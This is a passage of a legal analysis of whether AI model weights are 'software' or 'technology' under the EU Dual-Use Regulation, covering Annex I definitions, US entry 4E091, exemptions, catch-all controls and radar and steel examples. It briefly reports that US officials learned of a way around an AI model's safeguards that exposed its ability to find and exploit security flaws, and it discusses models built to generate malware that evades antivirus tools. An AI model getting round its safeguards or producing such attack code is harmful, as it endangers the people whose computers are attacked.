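A lawyer for an exporter could use the AI Act to argue that a court should not add weights to the definition of "software" by interpretation. The EU legislature named weights in that Act in 2024, and the same institutions are responsible for the export rules. On this argument, they would have written weights into Annex I if they had wanted the definition to include them.

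The definition's history greatly weakens this inference. The definition came from the international control groups and was already in the EU's lists under the 2000 regulation. The Parliament and the Council adopted the present Regulation in 2021, three years before the AI Act. Their failure to use a term from a later law on another subject is very weak evidence of what they meant by a term they had inherited.

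Different institutions also draft the two texts. The Parliament and the Council negotiated the AI Act's wording, whereas the Commission updates Annex I. The Commission could not easily change the definition of "software" on its own, because the EU list would then differ from the international lists it is supposed to follow.

That reply was stronger in 2024 than it is now. The Commission has since published the 2025 and 2026 editions of Annex I, and the addition of quantum computers showed that Member States can add items without unanimity in the international groups, so they could presumably have added an entry for weights too. AEB's summary of the 2026 additions does not mention AI models, which suggests that Member States had not agreed on such an entry.

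Yet the lack of an entry for weights in Annex I is little evidence of whether they are software, since chess programs have no entry either and are still software. Governments may have left weights out because they thought the existing definition already covered them, because they thought weights were technology, or because they did not want to control them.

General definitions also spare drafters from having to name every new product. "Software" in Annex I covers programs in languages invented after states agreed on the wording. The exporter's argument works only if weights are different enough from earlier programs to need their own mention. That depends on whether weights are a sequence of instructions, which the AI Act cannot settle.

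### Combining the authorities

The cases and statutes are most helpful for a file that contains a complete network. *Emotional Perception*, a British judgment, supports treating the network's operations and weights together as a program, and it removes the objection that a program cannot come from training. *UsedSoft* supports treating a downloaded copy like one on a disk. An ONNX file with its weights inside would therefore be difficult to exclude from the definition, as the textual argument already suggested.

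The authorities are divided on whether a file of weights alone is covered. The Court of Appeal's reasoning in *Emotional Perception* favours coverage, but the Supreme Court did not adopt its statement that the weights themselves are the program. *Sony v Datel* favours separating a program from the values it uses, but it concerned temporary values and copyright protection. The AI Act's separate mention of weights fits the narrow reading but does not require it. On these sources, the narrow reading is somewhat more likely, mainly because the strongest case for coverage applied a wider definition.

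An EU court would not have to follow any of these judgments on this question. The judgments about neural networks come from British courts and a German regional court, whose decisions do not bind the CJEU. The CJEU's own judgments interpret directives on computer programs, copyright and commercial agents. A court applying the Dual-Use Regulation would have to start with the definition in Annex I, and none of these judges had to decide what "a sequence of instructions" means in that definition.

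## Whether weights are "technology" instead

A weights file that is not a program may still fall under "technology", the other intangible category in Annex I. The file format can decide whether a model is "software", but it hardly matters for "technology", since a manual contains the same information on paper or on disk. The model's subject matters much more. There is a good argument that weights a company trained to design one controlled component are listed technology. There usually isn't one for the weights of a general-purpose language model, although they may be technology in a looser sense that no entry covers.

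### The definitions and the order of the test

The European Commission's 2025 edition of Annex I defines "technology" as "specific information necessary for the 'development', 'production' or 'use' of goods". Three of those words have definitions of their own:

- "Development" covers every phase before serial production, including design research, prototypes and the work of turning design data into a product.
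- "Production" covers every phase of making the goods, from production engineering to testing and quality assurance.
- "Use" covers operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing.

The information can take the form of 'technical assistance', such as training, skills and consulting, or of 'technical data', which is recorded. A weights file is a recording that can be used without its author's help, so it could only be technical data.

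These definitions apply to goods of any kind, so the oven settings of a biscuit factory count as technology, though no entry controls them. For Categories 1 to 9, the General Technology Note controls only technology that is "required" for listed goods, meaning the part that is "peculiarly responsible for achieving or extending" the performance, characteristics or functions that the list controls. For nuclear items in Category 0, the technology must instead be "directly associated" with the items.

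For a weights file, this gives a test with three questions:

1. Is the file specific information?
2. Is that information necessary to develop, produce or use some kind of goods?
3. Is it peculiarly responsible for the performance that an entry controls?

A file is technology if the answers to questions 1 and 2 are yes. An ordinary E entry in Categories 1 to 9 covers the file only if the answer to question 3 is also yes.

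### Is a weights file specific information?

Annex I does not define "specific information", as the European Commission acknowledges in its guidance for researchers. The guidance instead gives examples of what is usually not specific enough, such as sales brochures, process diagrams without detailed data, and photographs without dimensions, none of which would be enough on its own to make or run anything.

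Weights are detailed, but on their own they are more like another example in the guidance, a parts list that cannot be matched to drawings. A list of 140 screws is of little help to a manufacturer who does not know where they go, and the same is true of weights if the recipient does not know the model's architecture. In practice, though, the recipient usually gets a description of the architecture in the file's header or in a settings file sent with it.

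Annex I also gives examples of the forms technical data may take, including "models, formulae, algorithms, tables". Each of these words could arguably describe a neural network or part of one.

"Models" looks like the obvious match, but it follows blueprints, plans and diagrams, which suggests an engineering model, such as a scale model of a hull or a computer model of a turbine blade. The equivalent US definition has included the word since at least 1996, "well before AI models existed", according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The date is a good reason for caution, but the claim about AI is too strong, because American banks were already using neural networks to read cheques in the 1990s. "Formulae" comes straight after "models", so mathematical models seem to be covered too, and a trained network is a mathematical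 model with a very large number of fitted coefficients. The word could therefore cover neural networks, although it was not written with them in mind.

The word "tables" fits weights more clearly. A table of furnace temperatures is technical data, and a weights file consists mostly of labelled grids of numbers. However, an engineer can interpret each temperature but not each weight.

The EU list included "algorithms" by November 2025, but the Wassenaar Arrangement's definition, as Kolja Brockmann quotes it for SIPRI, has no such word between "formulae" and "tables". It is unclear when or why the word was added to the EU text. The answer would probably not change much for weights, because an algorithm is a method set out in steps, which describes the architecture and the inference code better than the numbers they use. Anyone who denies that weights are a "sequence of instructions" would also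 struggle to call them an algorithm.

These examples follow the words "such as", so weights do not have to match any of them exactly. Brockmann thinks technical data could "conceivably" include algorithms, training data and fully trained models. That seems right as to form, but it is harder to say what the file is information about.

### Weights that inform nobody

Suppose the Lyon company trains a network to design analogue-to-digital converters, chips that turn a continuous signal such as a radar echo into numbers. The customer types in the performance it wants and gets back a finished layout. The customer can now make the chip without having learned why the design works. One could object that the weights are therefore a tool and not information. Annex I puts tools in other subcategories, with production equipment in B and design programs in D.

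This objection assumes that information has to inform a person, and Annex I does not consistently require that. For example, it treats the codes and keys for frequency changers and cameras as technology, although an owner who types one in learns nothing about motors or optics. Chip factories receive layouts as files that their machines read and no human could follow line by line. It would be odd if such a layout were not technology for producing the chip.

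Entry 1E002.g supports the same reply because it lists "libraries" under technology. This indicates that data affecting how well equipment works can be classified as technology if it is not software. A neural network that replaced a detector's library of spectra would do the same job for the user.

The comparison is limited because a chemist can look up one explosive in a library, but no single weight corresponds to one substance. The term "library" is also marked only for Category 1, and the drafters may have written a separate entry because they doubted that the general technology entries covered libraries. The comparison works well for a recognition network in a detector but less well for a chatbot.

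A chatbot, on the other hand, can explain things. Just Security, an online forum on national security law, gives the example of a user abroad who tries to extract a missile guidance program or radar schematics from an American model. If someone can reliably get the production instructions for a listed item by asking for them, the weights can fairly be said to store those instructions in some form. The Munich court reasoned similarly about song lyrics in *GEMA v OpenAI*.

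That argument is strongest for text the model has memorised. A capable model can also work out answers that were not in its training data. Saying that its weights already contained those answers is a bit like saying that a geometry textbook contains every theorem that follows from its axioms. Such a model seems closer to an expert with relevant skills. Annex I covers skills as an example of technical assistance, but calling a file on a disk assistance is a stretch.

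So the objection fails as a general rule. An authority that relies on the reply still has to identify what information the file contains and which goods that information relates to.

### Which goods need the weights?

Technology can be "necessary" for making goods even if there are other ways to make them. Under the Commission's guidance, an unpublished new process for making a listed steel is controlled technology even though older processes exist. An exporter would therefore gain little by showing that a good engineer could design the same converter without the model.

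The word "goods" is more of an obstacle. Weights are necessary for running a model, but a model is not obviously goods, and the computer works without one. In Brockmann's quotation of the Wassenaar definition, the corresponding term is "a product", which covers software more naturally.

Entry 4E001.c suggests that "goods" in the EU text may be broader than the word suggests. The entry controls "technology" for developing "intrusion software", software that evades or defeats a computer's defences. If information about software could never be technology, 4E001.c would control nothing, which the drafters can hardly have intended. If "goods" can include software, almost any weights file is technology, because the inference code needs it to work. Sending the file abroad electronically would then be an export, but the weights would still not be on the list, since no entry covers ordinary inference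 code.

A model can be relevant to physical goods in two ways. The converter network helps someone develop a chip. A network inside a missile's infrared camera helps the camera operate by picking out a tank from the background, and that comes under "use".

An exporter could argue that technology for operating goods is not, on its own, technology for their "use". The definition of "use" joins six activities with "and", and the US government has long read the same wording as requiring all six. Weights that help a camera recognise tanks help to operate it but not to repair it. The General Technology Note in the EU text weakens this argument, because it exempts the minimum technology for the installation, operation, maintenance "or" repair of certain goods. That exemption would be largely unnecessary if technology for operation alone never counted as technology for "use".

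Even so, many E entries cover only technology for development and production, including 3E001 for certain integrated circuits and 1E001 for certain materials. The weights of a recognition network may therefore be technology but fall outside the entry an exporter would check first.

### The "required" test

The Commission's guidance explains "required" with the same kind of chip. In the list as it stood in 2020, one entry covered converters with a resolution of at least 16 bits and a sample rate above 65 million samples per second. The guidance considers two documents:

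- A design document explains how to exceed the sample rate but not how to reach 16 bits.
- A production manual explains how to make 16-bit converters, but only slower ones.

According to the guidance, neither document contains required technology, because neither explains how to achieve both parts of the controlled performance. This favours exporters, who could send the method for speed in one file and the method for resolution in another. But an authority that saw both files going to the same customer would have reason to consider them together.

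By the same test, the converter network's weights are a strong candidate for required technology if its designs reliably reach both thresholds and ordinary methods do not, but not if the network only makes slow 16-bit converters cheaper.

The US export rules use the same concept and illustrate it with a product that is controlled only if it runs at 400 megahertz or more. Production methods A, B and C together get the product to 399 megahertz, and adding D and E takes it to 400 or above. Only D and E are "required", although the manufacturer needs all five. Most of what an AI model has learned, such as grammar, arithmetic and general physics, is like A, B and C because it contributes to almost any design and is not peculiarly responsible for crossing a particular threshold.

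### A specialised model and a general-purpose one

Maraging steel is a very strong alloy used in uranium centrifuges, rocket casings and golf clubs. Entry 1C216 covers grades that can reach a tensile strength of 1,950 megapascals at 20 °C. Suppose a steelmaker trains a small neural network on confidential furnace records, and the network recommends an alloy mix and a heat treatment that make the steel exceed that strength. Entry 1E001 covers technology for producing this steel, and there is a strong case that the network's weights are such technology. If they are, the General Technology Note keeps them controlled even if the customer only wants to make golf clubs.

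The "required" test is harder to satisfy for a general-purpose language model that can discuss maraging steel along with tax law and poetry. The definition refers to a "portion" of technology, and nobody can cut the part about steel out of the file. Much of what the model has learned about steel probably comes from published sources, and information in the public domain is exempt. And if the model's advice only gets a steelmaker to 1,800 megapascals, the model is not responsible for the controlled performance.

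An authority could fairly reply to the point about the portion that a company exporting an encyclopedia with one page of controlled instructions has exported that page, however harmless the rest. The definition also says that different goods may share required technology, so having many uses does not free a model from control. But the authority would have to show that the model can give instructions that achieve the controlled performance, and that they do not simply summarise public literature. Experts could test the instructions by following them, though for some listed goods that would mean running a small weapons programme.

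Adapters make the exercise easier. Suppose the steelmaker starts with the general-purpose model and trains an adapter on its furnace records. Without the adapter, the recommendations reach 1,800 megapascals, and with it they reach 2,000. The adapter is then equivalent to methods D and E in the American example, and is the portion that meets the test. If the company merges the adapter into the weights, the same information is still there but is no longer separate from the rest, and the merged file is probably controlled as a whole.

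Brockmann's analysis for SIPRI makes a similar division by looking at how developers build a model. Basic learning algorithms have so many applications that in most cases they would not be "required", even if the finished model were controlled. Training data is not inherently enabling, but as developers select, label and structure it, it increasingly reflects what they want the model to do. Many arms producers collect and label their own data or commission a proprietary dataset, which makes it easier to tell whether the result is tied to a controlled item. Brockmann also accepts that controls cannot cover every transfer of widely applicable models without seriously disrupting trade and AI development.

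These indicators are useful evidence, but they should not replace the test. "Required" concerns what the information achieves, and under the Commission's guidance classification depends on objective technical criteria, not on the end use. If a developer sets out to build a model for controlled converters and fails, the weights are not required technology. A general chemistry model, however, might solve a controlled production problem by accident.

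### The American entry for model weights

US export rules define "software" and "program" in the same words as Annex I, so US practice is a good test of whether weights fall under software or technology. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs dual-use controls, put the weights of advanced models on the US control list for the first time. It listed them under a new entry, 4E091, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The E in the entry number marks technology, as it does in EU entries.

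The entry covered closed weights, meaning weights that the developer has not published, if training the model had taken at least 10²⁶ calculations. A common rule of thumb allows six calculations per weight for each fragment of training text. For a model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion fragments, that gives

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴

or about a sixteenth of the threshold. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, open-weight models were excluded, and companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could export controlled weights under a licence exception, except to countries under an arms embargo. The rule also reached some weights produced abroad with advanced chips made using American technology.

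It is less clear why the Bureau chose the letter E. Mayer Brown notes that the rule did not say whether models are technology. A likely reason is that US law defines technology to cover information necessary for the development, production or use of "a commodity, software, or other technology". An AI program cannot work without its weights, so they meet this definition even if no physical goods need them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes weights as the "cleanest fit" for export control because they are "the actual technology item itself".

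The letter can also affect transfers inside the United States. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign national there counts as an export to that person's home country, but releasing object code does not, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. A developer that treated its weights as compiled software could have argued that its foreign engineers were free to copy them. This may have made the technology label more appealing to officials, though that is a guess.

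The entry never had any practical effect. The Bureau announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, and did not enforce it while the formal rescission was pending. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about chips and data centres, formally rescinded the earlier rule only in November 2026. No American court had to decide whether the weights belonged under E.

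### The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models

With 4E091 out of use, the Commerce Department used a letter to control two particular models. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, that the company now needed a licence to export its new Mythos 5 or Fable 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Officials had reportedly learned of a way around the models' safeguards that gave users access to their full ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

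The letter is a poor guide to classification because it was an "is informed" letter, which US officials use to impose a licence requirement on a named company without first changing the list. It cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, and a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. The EU's nearest equivalent is a catch-all control on unlisted items, not an entry in Annex I.

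The letter also referred to the models themselves, not their weights. Mayer Brown points out that, if the models were the controlled item, the department was treating an AI model as controlled technology for the first time. Under the definition, technology must be necessary to develop, produce or use an item, yet the letter did not identify any such item for the models. Four members of Congress wrote to the department on 18 June asking it to explain its legal basis, including whether it had followed the statutory process for identifying an emerging technology (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

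Most of the legal criticism concerned ordinary users' access to Fable 5. They sent it questions and received answers but never had the weights. Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the model's technology, and Mayer Brown cites three official opinions from 2009 to 2014 in which the Bureau took the opposite view of cloud software. The same critics objected much less when it came to the weights themselves. Harvard Law Review accepts that giving someone access to the weights is probably a release of technology.

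On 26 June the department exempted a list of trusted organisations and their foreign staff, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the requirement on Mythos 5. Four days later it withdrew the requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity* that access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July with tighter safeguards.

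The European Commission responded on behalf of customers. On 14 June a spokesperson, quoted in News.at's *EU-Kommission prüft Folgen von KI-Beschränkung für Anthropic* (2026), said that such measures should not discriminate against partners and that the Commission was examining the consequences for European users. The spokesperson also called the episode a further reason for Europe to strengthen its technological sovereignty. The next day Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, wrote in a post that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026). These statements concern access and trade, and do not indicate how the Commission would classify weights under its own list.

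### How far the American example carries over

Entry 4E091 shows that a government can define "software" as the EU does and still classify weights as technology. This modestly supports the narrow reading of "program". The support would be stronger if the Bureau had explained that weights are not instructions. Without that explanation, it may have put the new entry under technology for convenience.

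The entry is weaker evidence that weights are technology in the EU. Annex I requires "specific" information, which the US definition does not, and it refers to "goods", where US law also names software and other technology. An EU lawyer can use entries such as 4E001.c to narrow the second difference, but has to argue for a point that US law states expressly.

The Bureau also did not try to fit weights into the "required" test. It based its threshold on the number of calculations used in training, not on whether a model could help someone make a faster converter or a stronger steel. The Bureau would have had little need for a new entry if the existing technology entries had clearly covered the most capable general-purpose models. The EU's technology entries rely on the same test, so an authority that wanted to apply them to such a model would first have to identify a listed item that its weights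 help someone make.

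## When an export of weights needs a licence

Exporting a weights file from the EU may not require a licence, even if the file counts as software or technology. Article 3 of the Dual-Use Regulation requires a licence only for items listed in Annex I, and no known entry there describes trained AI models as such. An entry written for something else, such as radar software, can still cover a weights file. Catch-all controls can also require a licence for an unlisted file because of who will use it or for what purpose.

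### What Annex I contains on AI

The European Commission's 2025 edition of Annex I has fifteen pages of general definitions, but none for artificial intelligence, machine learning, neural networks or model weights. The AI terms that do appear in them are mostly used in connection with other technologies. "Bias" refers to an error in accelerometer and gyroscope readings, and "algorithms" appears under image enhancement and signal processing.

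The known entries that name neural networks, 3A001.a.9 (neural network integrated circuits) and 4A004 (neural computers), cover hardware. Entry 4D001.a covers software specially designed or modified for developing or producing neural computers, which might include a chip-design program but not a language model that merely runs on one. An ordinary AI server is not a neural computer, because a training program adjusts the weights and the hardware only performs the calculations.

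The 500-series entries, the EU's own additions, come closer to AI. Entry 3A501.a.16 covers chips with a 'Total Processing Performance' of 6,000 or more, calculated as

2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bits per number)

A chip that performs 375 trillion multiply-and-add steps a second on 8-bit numbers scores 2 × 375 × 8 = 6,000, so it is on the list. A neuron in an AI model uses its weights in the same kind of step. The EU therefore controls such chips but has no known entry for the weights.

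The EU may have left out weights deliberately. According to a technical note, a chip also reaches the EU threshold with 150 trillion steps a second at 16 bits, but 2 × 150 × 16 is only 4,800, which is the threshold in the corresponding American rule. The drafters presumably adapted the American text and forgot to update this example. The American list had also gained an entry for weights in January 2025. Member States told the Commission of their additional commitments on 23 May 2025, and that same month the United States announced that it would drop the entry for weights. The EU adopted the chip controls without the control on weights, and no known public record explains why.

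Other 500-series entries cover hardware and materials, judging by the selection in Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Revises Dual-Use List* (2025). The software entry for quantum computers, 4D001.b.3, could cover some weights if they are software, but only those for developing or producing the machine. AlphaQubit, a neural network that Google DeepMind published in 2024, identifies errors in a quantum computer while it runs, which is use rather than development or production. A network that designs the layout of a quantum chip would be a better candidate.

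The 2026 edition of the EU control list does not seem to have changed much for model weights. Bollhalder (2026) reports in *EU-Dual-Use-Kontrollliste* that the Commission again added the EU's own controls to those agreed internationally. Most model weights have no encryption function, so the "libraries" that AEB mentions under information security are unlikely to include them. A company whose model breaks or builds encryption still has reason to read the new entry, because it could cover collections of technical data as well as code.

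### Models that write attack code

Some entries in Category 4 could cover a model because of what it can do to other people's computers. These entries depend on the term "intrusion software", meaning software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat protective measures, such as sandboxing. It must also extract or alter data, or make a program carry out instructions from outside. Entry 4D004 covers software specially designed or modified to generate, control or deliver intrusion software, and 4E001.c covers technology for developing intrusion software. Intrusion software itself is not on the list.

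Suppose a company trains a model on thousands of working attacks and sells it as a tool for producing malware that antivirus programs miss. If weights are software, 4D004 fits the model well. The entry does not fit a general coding model, even one that could produce the same malware on request, because nobody specially designed or modified that model for producing malware.

The technology entry, 4E001.c, gives the developer of a general model less protection because it contains neither "specially designed" nor "required", the word that narrows most technology entries. The index of defined terms marks "required" for Categories 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9, but not for 4. The weights would still have to be specific information necessary for developing intrusion software, and general programming skill is hardly specific to that. But this argument gets weaker as a model becomes more reliable at finding unknown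 flaws and turning them into attacks. American officials were worried about this ability in Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026.

A note to 4E001 exempts technology for "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response". Sending weights to a software maker so that it can find and fix flaws in its own software might qualify, but an unrestricted sale of the same weights would not.

### What "specially designed" requires

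Many software entries use the words "specially designed" or "specially designed or modified", which the general definitions in Annex I do not explain. The nearest official explanation is in the EU's 2024 guidelines on cyber-surveillance exports, under which an item is specially designed for covert surveillance if that was the main purpose of its development, even if it has other uses. The guidelines concern a different provision, but the same approach makes sense for Annex I. An authority would look at what the developer built the model to do, and could find evidence in the training data, the training objective and the product documents.

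A general-purpose model rarely meets this test. Its developer trained it for almost anything people do with text, and its ability to help with a radar is a by-product. When the drafters wanted to refer to ability, they used words such as "capable of", as in the entry on software for DNA synthesisers.

A looser reading of "specially designed" would also widen some exemptions, because Annex I uses the phrase to exempt items as well as to control them. Entry 3A201.b covers certain powerful superconducting magnets, but not those specially designed for medical imaging systems and exported as parts of them. If a magnet counted as "specially designed" for a scanner merely because it worked in one, the exemption would be much wider than the drafters could have wanted.

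The words "or modified" matter more for AI than for most products because so many models are altered versions of others. "Specially" probably applies to "modified" too, because otherwise an incidental change would be enough. The French *spécialement conçu ou modifié* and the German *besonders entwickelt oder geändert* are as ambiguous as the English. A developer who trains a general model for another week on recordings from a listed radar has specially modified it, but one who includes a thousand questions about radar among millions of others has not. Annex I gives no percentage for deciding the many cases in between.

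When a customer alters a copy of a model, the original keeps its control status. Otherwise, the developer could become subject to export controls because of a change someone else made months after the release.

### Exemptions for software and technology

Even a listed item may be exempt, and the available exemptions depend on whether it is classified as software or technology. The General Software Note and the Nuclear Software Note apply to software, and a corresponding pair of notes applies to technology.

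| Reason for exemption | If weights are software | If weights are technology |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retail sale | Exempt in Categories 1 to 9, except for information security | No exemption |
| In the public domain | Exempt in Categories 1 to 9 | Exempt in all categories |
| Basic scientific research | No exemption | Exempt in all categories |
| Patent application | No exemption | Minimum necessary information exempt in Categories 1 to 9 |
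| Needed to run an item with an export licence | Minimum "object code" exempt, except for information security | Minimum technology exempt, apart from a few named entries |

To qualify for the retail exemption, a product must be sold from stock "without restriction", in a shop or by post, phone or internet, and users must be able to install it without substantial further help from the supplier. A model file sold to anyone with a credit card could qualify, even if the buyer needs an expensive computer, because the installation test concerns only the supplier's help. A developer that negotiates a contract with each customer and sends engineers to set up the model is not making a retail sale.

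This note's exemptions for retail software and for the minimum software needed to run a licensed item do not cover information security software. Category 5 has its own rule for mass-market encryption products. The public domain exemption does cover published encryption software.

Treating weights as software makes it harder to exempt them when they are needed to run a licensed item. Suppose a company has a licence to export a camera whose recognition network is supplied in a separate file. The software note exempts only "object code", and an ordinary file of numbers is not compiled code, even if it is regarded as a program. If the weights are treated as technology instead, the same file could be exempt as the minimum needed to operate the camera. The company can avoid the problem by naming the weights in its licence application.

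In Category 0, the Nuclear Technology Note has a public domain exemption, but the Nuclear Software Note does not. Published weights specially designed to run listed uranium enrichment equipment would therefore be exempt as technology but still controlled as software. The difference may be a drafting accident, but an authority would have to apply the text as it stands.

### Basic research and a Dutch virus

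Annex I defines "basic scientific research" as work done principally to learn about fundamental principles or observable facts, and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim". A physics department that trains a network on particle collisions to look for unknown particles has a good claim to this exemption, but a materials laboratory that trains one to find a stronger alloy for rocket casings does not, even if its staff are academics.

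A Dutch case about a virus shows the risk of reading the exemption broadly. In 2011 Ron Fouchier and colleagues at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam made the H5N1 bird flu virus transmissible through the air between ferrets. The Dutch government required an export licence before Fouchier sent the paper to the American journal *Science*, and he applied under protest and got one. In 2013 a district court in Haarlem agreed with the government. It found that the research had a practical aim, and that the results were not already in the public domain because the team had combined known methods in a new way. An appeal court set the judgment aside in 2015 without settling what the exemptions mean, because Erasmus MC already had its licence and no longer had enough at stake.

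Publishing listed weights for the first time may itself need a licence. The definition of "in the public domain" covers software or technology that "has been made available", which suggests that publication must come before the export. When a company first puts listed weights on a public website, people outside the EU can download them as soon as everyone else can, so on a strict reading the upload needs a licence and only later copies are exempt. The strict reading seems right, because otherwise anyone could avoid the controls on even the most dangerous items by publishing them instead of sending them to one customer.

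### Open-weight licences

Most open-weight models do not need the public-domain exemption, because no entry covers them. The exemption matters for a published model built for a listed purpose. Such a model is in the public domain if it is available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Under the definition, copyright restrictions do not take it out of the public domain.

The simple case is a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0, which lets anyone copy the file and pass it on if they keep the notices and include a copy of the licence. Licences with conditions on use are not much harder to assess, because the conditions restrict what people do with the model rather than who may have it. A licence may forbid people to use a model for fraud, or require very large companies to ask for separate permission, as Meta has done with its Llama models, and still let everyone share the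 file.

Some licences also require anyone who shares the model to impose the same conditions on the recipient. This restricts dissemination in a sense, but the GNU General Public License, which covers much of the world's free software, has a similar requirement. Software under that licence is presumably still in the public domain for export purposes.

Weights released under a licence that forbids sharing are a harder case. Developers can argue that the ban is a copyright restriction, which does not take something out of the public domain under the definition. A book in a shop is in the public domain even though the buyer may not photocopy it. But this argument assumes that the weights are protected by copyright, which is doubtful when a training program has produced the numbers without a human author. Without copyright, the ban is only a contract term, and the definition makes no exception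 for those. A ban on copying also stops all dissemination of the weights, because nobody can pass them on without copying the file, whereas a reader can tell others what a book says. An authority would therefore have good reason to refuse the exemption.

Tencent's licences for some of its Hunyuan models go further and exclude the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea from the territory where people may use or distribute them. Dissemination on those terms can hardly be called unrestricted, and the same is true when the developer approves each applicant before they can download the weights. Meta released its first LLaMA model to researchers this way in 2023, and somebody leaked the weights within about a week. The definition does not specify who must have made the item available, so one could argue that the leak put the file in the public domain. A court would probably hesitate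 to let a breach of the rules remove the controls, though the controls would achieve little after a few thousand downloads.

### The catch-all controls

Article 4 of the Dual-Use Regulation covers dual-use items that are not in Annex I. An exporter needs a licence if the national authority has informed it that the items are or may be intended for one of these uses:

- Work on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or on missiles that can deliver them.
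- A military end-use, if the buyer's country or the destination is under an arms embargo.
- Use as parts of military items that somebody exported from that Member State without the necessary licence.

An exporter who knows of such a use must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. Member States can extend this duty to exporters who only have grounds to suspect such a use. Flanders and Wallonia have both done so, according to a notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026). A company in Ghent may therefore need a licence where a company in another Member State would not.

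"Military end-use" covers only three things: incorporation into items on a military list, the use of production, test or analytical equipment to make or maintain such items, and the use of unfinished products in a plant that makes them. If an embargoed army loads a recognition network into an armed drone, the network is incorporated into a military item. A language model that the same army uses to summarise intelligence reports does not obviously fit any of the three. Article 4 does not mention cyberattacks, so an authority worried about a model's hacking ability would need another ground for requiring a licence.

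Article 5 covers unlisted cyber-surveillance items, which Article 2(20) defines as dual-use items specially designed for the covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunication systems. An exporter needs a licence if the authority has informed it that the items may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter whose own checks reveal such a use must notify the authority. Most AI models fall outside Article 5 because they are not specially designed for covert surveillance. According to the 2024 guidelines, facial recognition does not automatically count as a cyber-surveillance item, because people also use it for identification and authentication.

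Under Article 9, a Member State can require licences for unlisted dual-use items for reasons of public security or human rights, and this is the most likely route for controlling a powerful general model. According to Global Sanctions, national lists made under Article 9 apply to all destinations outside the EU customs territory unless an entry provides otherwise. If the Netherlands listed a type of model, a French company would not automatically need a licence to export it, but the French authority could require one under Article 10 by informing the company of a security or human rights concern.

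The exemptions in Annex I probably do not limit these catch-all powers. The General Software Note provides that "Categories 1 to 9 of this list do not control" certain software, but catch-all powers exist to cover items that the list does not control. The technology note is worded more broadly and provides that "controls" on transfers do not apply to information in the public domain. An exporter could argue that this includes catch-all controls. The argument is weak, because the note must be applied together with the technology entries of Annex I, and it is available only if weights are technology. Either way, requiring a licence to send someone a file they can download from a public website would achieve very little.

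### Is "items" wide enough to include anything?

Article 2(1) defines dual-use items as "items, including software and technology" with both civil and military uses. Even if weights were neither software nor technology, an authority could point to the word "including", which normally introduces examples. The list is clearly incomplete, since it does not mention goods such as lathes, which are certainly items. On this argument, weights are dual-use items because people can use them for both civil and military purposes, so the catch-all controls apply to them.

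The argument for reading "items" widely is sound, but a catch-all control still requires an export, and electronic transmission counts as an export only for software and technology. The wide reading therefore does not help an authority when the company sends the weights over the internet, as nearly every company would.

If weights are neither software nor technology, Article 4 can apply to them only when they travel on a physical medium. A drive in a parcel is goods, and what people can do with it depends partly on what it contains, so the authority could apply Article 4 to the parcel but not to a download of the same file. A court would be reluctant to accept that result. It could avoid it by reading "instructions" broadly enough to make weights a program, or by reading "goods" broadly enough to make them technology. The second seems easier because Annex I already has an entry for technology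 about software. A company would therefore take a considerable risk by relying on its weights being neither software nor technology.

### Three exports under three labels

The consequences are easier to see with particular models. In each case below, the Lyon company sends the weights electronically.

| Model | Weights as software | Weights as technology | Weights as neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight general model | No licence in normal circumstances | Almost certainly no licence | No licence |
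| Private model that tracks targets for a listed ground radar | Licence needed under 6D002 | Depends on what the recipient does with the weights | No licence |
| Model specially designed for covert surveillance | Licence needed if Article 5 applies, or if an entry covers the package | Licence needed if Article 5 or a technology entry applies | No licence |

The company releases the general model under Apache 2.0. As software, its weights match no known entry, because the company did not specially design them for anything on the list. As technology, they would usually fail the "required" test. Only 4E001.c raises some concern, if the model is very good at attacking computers. In that case, the company should determine whether 4E001.c applies before the first upload, when the public domain exemption may not yet be available. After the upload, it makes little practical difference whether the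 weights are classed as software or technology.

It has a large effect on the radar model. Entry 6A008 covers radars that can predict a target's position beyond the next pass of the beam, with exceptions for several civil types. Suppose the antenna turns once every 4 seconds and an aircraft flies at 250 metres per second, so it travels a kilometre between passes. The company's network uses earlier echoes to predict the aircraft's position 6 seconds ahead, half a kilometre beyond where it will be at the next pass. The customer already owns a listed ground radar and will load the weights into the radar's computer.

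As software, the weights fall under 6D002, which covers software specially designed for the "use" of such a radar. The company needs a licence even if the customer only wants to watch civil aircraft. For a customer in Toronto, it could probably rely on the EU's general authorisation EU001, which covers most listed items for Canada and a few other close partners. For a customer in Brazil, it would have to apply for its own licence.

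If the weights are treated as technology, they may need no licence. The main entries, 6E001 and 6E002, cover technology for developing and producing radars, and this customer is doing neither. Entry 6E101 covers technology for use, but for these radars only if it is designed for airborne applications and usable in missiles. The weights would probably need a licence if the company sent the same file to a manufacturer that will build it into new radars, because they would then contribute to development or production and, since they provide the controlled tracking function, would probably meet the "required" test.

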